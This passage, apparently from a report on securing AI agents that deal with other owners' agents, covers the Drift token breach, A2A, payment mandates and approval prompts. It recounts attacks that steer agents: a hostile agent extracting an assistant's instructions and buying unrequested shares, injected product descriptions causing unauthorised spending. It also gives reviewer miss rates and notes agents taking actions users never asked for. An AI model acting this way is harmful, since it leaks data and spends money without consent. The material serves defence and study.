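Much of this can be done without a person. A policy check could block wallet data or health records from going to anyone the owner hasn't named, which would have stopped the relay game and the go-between. The check is also useful between agents with the same owner. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a set of privacy tests for agents, includes a case in which a user's health agent must tell the same user's social agent which foods to avoid at a group dinner without revealing the diagnosis. It also has cases between users, such as two fitness agents that must plan a joint workout without revealing that one person has a heart condition. What an agent should share is similar in both kinds of case, because it depends on what the other agent needs to know.

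A check for private data would not have stopped the false accusation, because it contained no private data. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how often agents may post and how many times a message may pass between agents (hops). A limit of five comments per agent would have removed at least 103 of the 299 comments. A limit of two hops would have kept the relay game to three agents instead of six. But hop limits depend on software recognising the message as the same one at each hop, and the go-between had rewritten the attacker's request in its own words.

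## Agents from another company: the Salesloft Drift breach and the A2A protocol

On those two networks, agents of different owners mostly dealt with each other without anyone's approval. Companies tend to be more careful with a supplier's agent, which starts work only after an administrator approves its connection to the company's systems. But in August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through connections that administrators had approved.

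### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers can connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep records of their clients, sales and support cases. The connection uses *OAuth*, a standard that lets people give one service access to their account on another without sharing a password. An administrator signs in to Salesforce and approves the access Drift requests. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a *refresh token*, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens without involving the administrator again.

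The attackers got these tokens from Salesloft. The company said, in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that they had been in its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. In September the news site CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

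Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence group, described the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, including support cases and client accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues think these credentials were the attackers' main target.

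Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Larsen later told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. Neither figure measures how much each organisation lost.

### Why the administrators' approval didn't help

Each customer had, in effect, a human gate in front of Drift, because an administrator had approved it. Most of those approvals were probably reasonable, since Drift was a real product and the attackers didn't need to manipulate its model. But Salesforce could check only that a request carried a valid token, not that it came from Drift, so a copied token worked as well as the original, as with the stolen signing keys.

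A strict reading of the ownership rule requires a person to approve each of Drift's requests. That might have stopped the theft, but few companies could work that way. If a chat agent looks up 400 records a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone would spend more than three hours a day on approvals. A person therefore approves the connection once, and the customer then depends on the supplier to protect the token.

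A policy check on the customer's side could have kept working after the supplier's security failed. A chat agent that looks up one visitor at a time has no obvious need to export every support case, so the check could have blocked the export or limited how many records Drift could read in an hour.

The breach also shows that narrow access can limit the damage. On 9 August, the attackers used stolen tokens for the Drift Email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could reach only accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

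### How revocation worked

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This cut off the attackers' access through Drift to every customer's Salesforce data at once, without hundreds of administrators having to act.

But investigators can revoke only the tokens they know about. Salesloft had first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the email tokens had been stolen, 19 days after the attackers had used them. Google revoked those tokens and disconnected its email service from Drift. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

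Revocation also couldn't recover the stolen data. If a support case contained a password for another system, that password kept working until the customer changed it. Customers had to search their records for secrets and replace each one. The attackers had deleted the records of their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still look there for evidence of what was stolen.

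One-time approvals also accumulate. Suppose Ana connects one outside service a month and never removes any. Each service has an independent 1% chance per year of having her token stolen. After three years she has 36 connections, and the chance of at least one theft in the following year is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. If she had kept only the 12 she still used, it would be about 11%. Approvals that expire unless renewed would prompt her to remove the connections she no longer uses.

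### How A2A works

Drift's connections were built into one product, whereas *A2A* (Agent2Agent) is a general protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it. The foundation promotes A2A as a way for agents to delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", but the ownership rule would put a person at that handoff.

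Suppose Ana's calendar agent wants a delivery slot from the haulier's booking agent. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange can go as follows:

1. The calendar agent fetches the booking agent's *agent card*, a file that normally sits at a fixed address on the haulier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the kinds of credential it accepts.
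2. The calendar agent checks the website's security certificate, and the card's signature if it has one.
3. The calendar agent gets a credential by some route outside A2A, such as the haulier's sign-in service, and sends it with every request. The haulier's server must check it each time.
4. The calendar agent asks for two hours on Thursday. The booking agent either answers at once or opens a *task*, a piece of work with its own number and status.
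5. If the booking agent needs to know the weight of the load, it pauses the task and asks. The task resumes when the calendar agent answers.
6. If the next step needs permission that the booking agent lacks, it pauses the task again and requests authorization. The calendar agent can negotiate, refuse or pass the request to Ana.
7. The booking agent returns a confirmation and marks the task as complete.

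The fifth step can repeat, and *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, points out that A2A does not limit how many times. It also notes that the caller's trust in everything that follows depends on the card, which the other agent's operator writes about its own agent.

### What a signed card proves

Under A2A 1.0, a company can publish a card without signing it, although the specification advises callers to verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

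A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the caller must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Ghumare describes two attacks that use cards. In the first, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address for requests. Signatures can stop this if the caller knows which key to expect. In the second, the card's descriptions contain instructions for the model that reads them. A signature doesn't protect against this if the signer wrote the instructions.

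Callers also need to prove who they are, which takes work for every pair of companies. AGNTCY, a project that develops an identity system for agents, says in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that someone usually has to register each agent with each partner and manage a secret for it. Twenty agents and ten partners would need 200 registrations. A draft internet standard would let an agent use a web address as its name and publish its keys there, so a partner could identify it without registering it first, but would still need a reason to trust it.

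### What A2A leaves to each company

A2A standardises how agents ask for things more than it standardises what they may have.

| Matter | What A2A specifies | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Its format and how to sign it | Whether to sign it, and whose signatures to trust |
| Finding agents | A fixed web address for the card | Which catalogues of agents to use, if any |
| Caller's identity | The server must authenticate every request | Which credentials to accept and how callers get them |
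| Authorization | The server must check every request | The rules it applies |
| Permission during a task | How an agent pauses and asks | What the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| Further questions | How an agent asks for more information | How many it may ask |

The fifth row describes a part of the protocol that can bring human approval into a long chain of agents. Suppose the haulier's booking agent has passed part of the job to a warehouse's agent, which needs permission to open a gate after hours. The warehouse's agent pauses and asks the booking agent, which pauses and asks the calendar agent, which asks Ana. AGNTCY considers this an advantage because the person who decides knows both the original goal and the specific action that needs approval.

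If the credential then travelled back along the same chain, every agent on the way could read it. The specification therefore advises companies to send it directly to the agent that requested it. Under its current draft, a pause for authorisation does not itself authorise anything, and an agent can't assume that a credential for one step covers later messages in the task.

But A2A doesn't define what the credential covers, when it expires or how to cancel it, and these three things determined the damage in the Drift breach. A company could follow A2A fully and still issue a credential as broad as the ones the attackers stole.

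Policy checks are also harder because an A2A request has no field that names the action the caller is requesting. Agent cards list skills, but the request is free text, so the receiving agent has to infer the action. Software at the boundary can see that Ana's agent sent a message but not whether it is trying to book a slot or cancel one. AGNTCY's own checks therefore compare tool names when the agent calls a tool. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the action in advance. The receiver could use this declaration only to narrow what the caller may do, since otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it.

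### Session smuggling

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an outside agent could misuse the rounds of questions in A2A, a technique it calls *agent session smuggling*. In the demonstration, a user talked to a financial assistant, which passed requests for market news to a malicious research assistant on another system.

In the first test, the research assistant responded to the request for news with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final reply. In the second test, the research assistant added instructions to the exchange, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. In both tests the user got the expected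 news summary, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

Unit 42 says the attack does not reveal a vulnerability in A2A. The research assistant was a party to the conversation and used A2A as its designers intended, since an agent that books travel or deliveries often needs to ask questions. The same attack could happen under any protocol in which agents remember earlier messages. The fault lay in the financial assistant, which treated its partner's messages as reasons to disclose data and buy shares, and in the surrounding software, which allowed those actions.

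A limit on the number of rounds would give only partial protection. It might have cut the first exchange short, but the log of the second has only four extra actions between the request for news and the purchase.

Unit 42 reports no success rates and had not seen the attack used outside its tests. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. This partly supports the ownership rule, because a company's own agents are less likely to be deliberately hostile. But Costello's attack on ServiceNow required only that an ordinary agent read hostile text.

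Unit 42, whose parent company sells products for this purpose, proposes four defences. The first, which it considers the most effective, is human approval for sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence. When an agent tries to buy shares, for example, the surrounding software stops it and asks the user through a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification. If the model wrote the request itself, it might describe the purchase misleadingly or ask the wrong person, as Ash did.

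This would probably have stopped the purchase. It would have stopped the leak only if the software also treated disclosing a conversation as a sensitive action, because otherwise the user would never have seen a prompt.

The second defence is to record what the user asked for and compare each message from the other agent with it. If the user asked about market news and the other agent turns to the user's account, the software ends the conversation. This could catch an abrupt change of subject, but the questions in the first test looked like requests for clarification, and a patient attacker can stay close to the topic. Unit 42 also recommends signed agent cards, which prevent impersonation but don't protect against a trusted agent that someone has taken over. Finally, it suggests showing users what their agents are doing in real time.

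Giving the financial assistant less access would have made both attacks harder. It did not need the power to buy shares or the user's earlier conversation to pass on a request for news. Software could have withheld both until the exchange with the research assistant was over.

### Approval given in advance

Many people would want to approve a purchase their agent makes through another company's agent. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) lets them do so beforehand. The user signs a *mandate*, a digital statement of what an agent may buy or pay, and the companies that handle the payment then check the mandate.

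Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyse version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. If the user is present, they approve the finished cart. The new version also lets the agent buy while the user is away. Suppose Ana wants oak boards for up to €400 from either of two merchants:

1. Her shopping agent writes these limits into two *open mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
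2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls, shows her the limits and gets her consent. The signed mandates include her agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
3. Ana leaves. Her agent chooses boards and fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
4. The agent writes two *closed mandates* for this cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can apply the payment to a different cart.
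5. The merchant checks the purchase mandates. The company that holds Ana's payment details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this payment only.
6. The merchant and the payment company return receipts, which serve as evidence in a dispute.

Ana approves once, as Drift's customers did, but she gives away much less.

| | Drift's token for Salesforce | AP2 mandate for Ana's boards |
|---|---|---|
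| Who can use it | Anyone with a copy | An agent with the matching private key |
| What it permits | Reading the data that the customer opened to Drift | A purchase within the signed limits |
| How often | Repeatedly, until someone revokes it | Once, unless the limits allow repeats |

The mandate also caps her loss. If every check works, at worst she pays €400 for boards she doesn't want. A mandate for repeat purchases needs more thought, because €50 a week for a year adds up to €2,600.

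These arrangements don't fit the ownership rule neatly. Ana approves the limits rather than the specific transaction, and she may not know which merchant's agent hers will deal with. The boundary between the two owners then depends mostly on policy checks.

### What a mandate misses

The signatures protect the transaction after the agent has put it together, but not the product descriptions, messages and tool results the agent read beforehand. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, but on their own test system, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

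*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) measured how well ordinary product descriptions could steer a shopping agent, using the models that AP2's sample agents run on by default. In one attack, which succeeded in 90% of trials, the agent fetched another user's payment details. In a second, which succeeded in 56%, it assembled a validly signed cart whose contents differed from what the user had been shown. A third caused unauthorised spending in 73.3%. The same weakness appeared in 17 Google models and in Google's consumer assistant.

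A valid mandate can therefore still fail to protect Ana from overpaying. If she allows up to €400 and suitable boards cost €250, a merchant's description could steer her agent to a €390 set, and she would pay an extra €140 without any limit being broken. She could set the limit at €260, but then the purchase would fail if prices rose slightly.

The user may also be unable to tell from a mandate who she is dealing with. Aviv and colleagues note that she may approve a purchase from a marketplace while an unnamed seller supplies the goods and sets the price.

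Other gaps lie in the checks themselves. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, a study from Ariel University in Israel, found 14 flaws in AP2's sample code. Three appear only in the Python version and eight appear in the Go version too. The remaining three come from the specification, so neither version fixes them:

- **Payee:** AP2 doesn't enforce limits on who receives the money.
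- **Freshness:** it doesn't ensure that a message is new, so someone could reuse an old one. Version 0.2 did add other defences against reuse.
- **Email address:** it accepts the address in a request as the user's without proof that the caller is that user.

The first gap matters most for the boundary between owners. Ana can limit the amount, but that doesn't control whether the money goes to the merchant or to a thief.

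One flaw in both versions is that the code doesn't check whether someone has revoked a token, so Ana could cancel a payment and the token would still work. Another is a race, in which two requests use the same token at nearly the same moment and both pass the check before the software marks the token as used. Ana could then pay €800 despite her €400 limit. Louck tested this with two copies of the checking program and got a double payment in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was a tenth of a millisecond, and in 57% when it was two milliseconds. There were no double payments with a single copy.

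Louck established almost all the AP2 flaws by reading the code alone, but also tested one on a running server, where a set of merchant tools responded to callers without checking their identity. Companies might not copy the sample code into real payment systems, though developers often start from such code.

### Finding the right agent to pay

Louck found similar weaknesses in how agents on two other platforms find whom to pay. Fetch.ai's software looks up other agents' addresses in a central registry and doesn't verify the addresses it gets back. When Louck substituted a false registry, the software delivered a message containing a payment credential to the wrong server. Coralos, which lets one server hire agents from another, requests a payment address from the other server and accepts whatever address it returns.

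Louck reports that attacks exploiting flaws of this kind succeed 100% of the time, whichever model the agent uses. That figure applies only when the attacker already controls the registry or the other server, so it doesn't estimate how often such thefts would happen. It does show that a better model wouldn't help once the attacker has that control.

Louck also tested a trick whose success does depend on the model. A service's marketplace description claimed that the rules required payments to go to a certain address. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral complied in 99–100% of trials and GPT-4o in 68%, while Gemini Pro and two Claude models never did. Cheaper models, which a company is likely to use for routine purchases, were generally the most vulnerable.

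Policy checks outside the model can close many of these gaps. Louck built a program that sits between agents and payment services, checks signatures and callers' identities, and lets only one request at a time use a token. It stopped most of the attacks that passed through it and blocked none of 10,000 legitimate requests. But it needs registries to sign their responses, and Louck tested it only against the attacks in the study. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers AP2 and three others, concludes that the checks must confirm that the authorization, payment and service belong to the same deal, as well as checking each message separately.

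*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* proposes a defence that treats the user's signed request as a limit on what the agent can do. In the tests, software blocked the attacks on payment details and on the contents of the cart, with no false alarms. Software could not detect the unauthorised spending, so the defence shows the spending to the user and asks for confirmation. Ana would then have to notice that €390 is too much for the boards, which she can judge better than the payment company can.

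## Human approval in coding agents

Ana may be less likely to notice that €390 is too much for the boards if she has already approved many other requests that day. Reid and colleagues worry about this kind of approval by reflex, and the best evidence on it comes from coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's computer. These agents ask for permission so often that their makers can measure how people respond. However, the developer is approving actions by their own agent, so the evidence applies only indirectly to messages from foreign agents.

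### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could originally read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file or ran most commands. When the model requests such a command, the software around it pauses and shows the request to the developer, who can allow it, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind.

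Developers often have little information when deciding whether to approve an agent's action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

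Even a developer who understands the command may not know enough about what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the approval prompt doesn't show that the report contains the full invoices.

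Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
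| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half but took twice as long as the shortest one. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real users may do worse than these volunteers because they see harmful requests much less often.

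For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners mostly understood agents through what they could observe, such as output and changed files, and were less sure what happened out of view. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can undo an action. They also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

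### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Users may read plans more closely because plans explain what the agent intends to do and are far less frequent than commands. They may also reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

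Anthropic also tested attention directly, with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

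People did much better in the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions and took about eight seconds per decision. The prompts described each action in plain language, and with only 18 of them, nobody reached the point at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

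Yan's other two groups got fewer prompts but did not block more of the excessive actions. In one group, an automatic reviewer let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants, who approved 46% of the excessive ones. In the other group, participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, but it suggests that reducing prompts isn't enough to make people careful.

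*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check each action.

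People find it harder still to notice when an attacker has taken over their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Li and colleagues found that useful warnings interrupt the work and are easy to check.

Many developers avoid permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work and stepping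 in.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Sandboxing removes the need for many approval prompts. In Claude Code, the operating system restricts commands to certain folders, and a separate program restricts which internet addresses they can contact. The developer has to approve an action only if it would cross one of these limits. InfoQ (2025) reported that this reduced prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The limits are policy checks, so they work the same way however many commands the agent runs.

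An automatic reviewer can then handle most of the remaining requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. A second model reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people received three requests instead of 720.

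Anthropic's equivalent is *auto mode*, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Ordinary software immediately allows actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder. A second model reviews nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so a misleading web page can't influence it directly. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software goes back to asking the user.

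Anthropic has published several measurements of how often this reviewer is wrong:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks devised with the safety company Apollo Research | 7% missed, down from 12% before improvements |

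The second result comes closest to everyday use, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

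In the test with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that the reviewer allowed. If both had checked every command, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

Evidence from real work also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

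### Checks on work passed between agents

Claude Code can give parts of a job to subagents, which serve the same user as the main agent. The ownership rule would allow this work without review, but auto mode checks it at three points. According to Anthropic, the reviewer first examines the task description and can stop the subagent from starting. It then reviews the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. Finally, it examines the subagent's work and report before the main agent reads the report.

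The first check is necessary because a subagent receives its task as though it came from the user. A reviewer that looked only at the subagent's conversation would therefore assume the user had authorised everything in it. The last check is for subagents that started with a harmless task but were misled by something they read. It is weaker because a suspicious report still reaches the main agent with a warning attached.

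The reviewer also checks messages between agents before the software delivers them, but its default rules allow messages between agents working together in one session. In that respect, auto mode is closer to the ownership rule.

Similar checks might have stopped Costello's attack on ServiceNow, since the administrator had never asked anyone to copy a confidential ticket. But the reviewer doesn't receive what the agent has read, so it can't always tell where a detail such as a ticket number came from. If the administrator's request was vague, the reviewer might have allowed the copy.

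### What a thousand approvals cost

If each of Ana's 20 agents sends 50 messages a day and she has to approve them all, she has 1,000 approvals to make. At 15 seconds each, they take four hours and ten minutes. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people spent close to 15 seconds on the shortest prompt, and with it they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. With the best prompt, which took 33 seconds, Ana would need more than nine hours.

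Most of that time would achieve little. If one message a day is harmful and Ana catches 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, she will stop one about every 20 days, after spending about 83 hours on approvals.

She could instead approve only actions that she can't undo. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, a model judged that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate she would have eight approvals a day, which would take less than five minutes even at 33 seconds each. But nearly half of the actions in that study were software engineering, and a workshop whose agents mostly write to customers would have more irreversible actions. A third choice is to approve only the first contact with each new party, as OpenClaw does with unknown senders. The table assumes two new parties a day.

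| What Ana approves | Approvals per day | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | 1,000 | Harmful messages she approves by habit, and harm done without a message, such as a direct edit to a shared order |
| Irreversible actions | About 8 | Private details in ordinary replies, unless the software treats disclosure as irreversible, and small changes that add up |
| First contact with a new party | About 2 | An approved supplier that attackers later compromise, requests relayed by an acquaintance, and problems among her own agents |

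Approving only the first contact did not protect Drift's customers. Requiring human approval for irreversible actions could have helped if the software had classified a bulk export of customer records as irreversible. This requirement would also apply to Ana's own agents, which the ownership rule would exempt.

Such a gate depends on software to recognise the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that approval protects only against the effects that the prompts cover. If Ana wants to approve large payments, for example, the software also needs a limit on the total of the small ones. The paper also simulated users who become less careful with each prompt, and found that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are about the actions that matter.

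### Whether a weak gate is better than none

Requiring human approval makes someone responsible for the decision. If Ana's agent commits her to a year's supply of timber, both she and the supplier may want a record that she agreed. Approval can also catch glaring errors. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action let the agent publicly announce that the user was travelling only 21% of the time, though they let it make an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time.

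Even inattentive owners can slow an attack that needs several approvals. If six owners each refused independently as often as Anthropic's testers did, a message like the relay game would get past all of them about 42% of the time. If tired owners refused only 5% of the time, that would rise to about 74%.

The argument from responsibility is weaker if people can't judge what they approve. Among Yan's participants who had written rules, a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A log would make the user look responsible for all 133, though the user had asked for none of them.

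An approval gate can also make other people less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, some working alone and others checking boards that a robot had already inspected. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five.

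Suppose Ana's bookkeeper normally catches 84% of wrong payments, the same share that people working alone found. Ana starts approving payments first, and the bookkeeper relaxes and catches only 66%. If Ana catches 13.6%, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.66) = 71%

so the extra gate has made things worse. With these figures, Ana would have to catch more than 53% for her approval to help at all. These numbers are only illustrative, since checking payments isn't the same task as inspecting circuit boards.

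Second checks don't always have this effect. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found that second inspectors spent less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but the pair still found more than one person did alone. When the second inspectors couldn't see the marks, there was no sign that they made less effort. Ana could therefore ask her bookkeeper to check payments without knowing which ones she had approved. She could also limit her own approvals to a few payments and read them properly. If she then caught 60% of the wrong ones, about the rate in Yan's study, she and a relaxed bookkeeper would together catch 86%, slightly more than the bookkeeper caught alone.

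## Authority limited to each task

Under the main alternative to the ownership rule, Ana grants authority for one task, and software checks each request against that grant, whoever owns the agent that sends it. Her own agents get no special trust, and a foreign agent doesn't need her approval for something she has already authorized. Ana and her bookkeeper would have fewer payments to check because agents could make only the payments she had asked for.

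### One grant passed down a chain

Suppose Ana wants to pay her timber supplier's October invoices. Her office agent manages the job and passes the invoices to her accountant's bookkeeping agent, which works out what Ana owes and asks her banking agent to send the money. A *broker*, a program that no model controls, issues an access token to each agent in turn, and Ana approves only the first token.

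| Agent | What its token permits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's office agent | Read the supplier's October orders and invoices, and pay the supplier up to €900 | 6 pm |
| Accountant's bookkeeping agent | Read the October invoices, and pay the supplier up to €900 | After an hour |
| Ana's banking agent | Pay the supplier €640, once | After five minutes |

The authority narrows at each step and can never grow, which engineers call *attenuation*. Let *A*₁ be the set of actions that the office agent's token permits, and *T*₂ the set that it wants the bookkeeping agent to have. The broker grants only what is in both:

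*A*₂ = *A*₁ ∩ *T*₂

If the office agent asks for authority it doesn't have, the bookkeeping agent doesn't get that authority either. The same calculation limits the banking agent to part of *A*₂.

The broker also binds each token to the receiving agent's software, so a copy alone is useless. If Ana hears that someone has broken into the accountant's systems, she can revoke the bookkeeping agent's token. The broker then also rejects the banking agent's token, because it came from the revoked one. The office agent can keep working.

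A policy check outside the model compares every action with the token. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, the bookkeeping agent may follow it, but the broker will block the payment.

Under the ownership rule, Ana would have had to approve the dealings with her accountant's agent, but her office agent could have asked her banking agent for any payment without her approval. With the tokens, all three agents must pass the same test. The tokens still allow some misuse, because the bookkeeping agent needs authority to pay before it can pass that authority on. An attacker who controlled that agent could have the supplier paid €900 instead of €640, but couldn't send the money to anyone else.

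### Two ways to narrow a token

In *token exchange*, a program presents one token to an issuing server and gets another in return, usually for a different service. The 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets the new token name both Ana and her agent, so the bank can see that the agent is acting for her. The token can also name only Ana, in which case the bank can't distinguish the agent from her.

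The standard leaves much of the chain above to whoever builds the broker. The new token can be narrower than the old one but doesn't have to be. The old token normally stays valid, and revoking it doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that came from it. A token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but under the standard this list is "informational only", and services must ignore it when deciding on access. A bank that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a payment on the grounds that the request came through the accountant's agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to preserve and check the whole path.

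*Macaroons* are tokens that a holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. The holder adds a restriction, such as "only this supplier", and calculates a new signature from the restriction and the old signature. The next agent receives the new signature but not the old one. It can add more restrictions, but it can't remove any because it can't recover the earlier signature. The issuer knows the original secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

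### What a hijacked subagent can reach

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that combines these ideas. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asked what the agent could then do.

A review of four common ways of building agents found that three software frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in limits on delegated authority, so a hijacked agent's requests would go through unless the developer had added checks. MCP's authorization rules gave partial protection. They use short-lived tokens that each work with only one server, but they don't narrow authority as one agent passes work to another.

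Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, and judged CrewAI and AutoGen from their code and MCP from its specification. They note that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume otherwise. Protection in practice may be weaker than the specifications suggest. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

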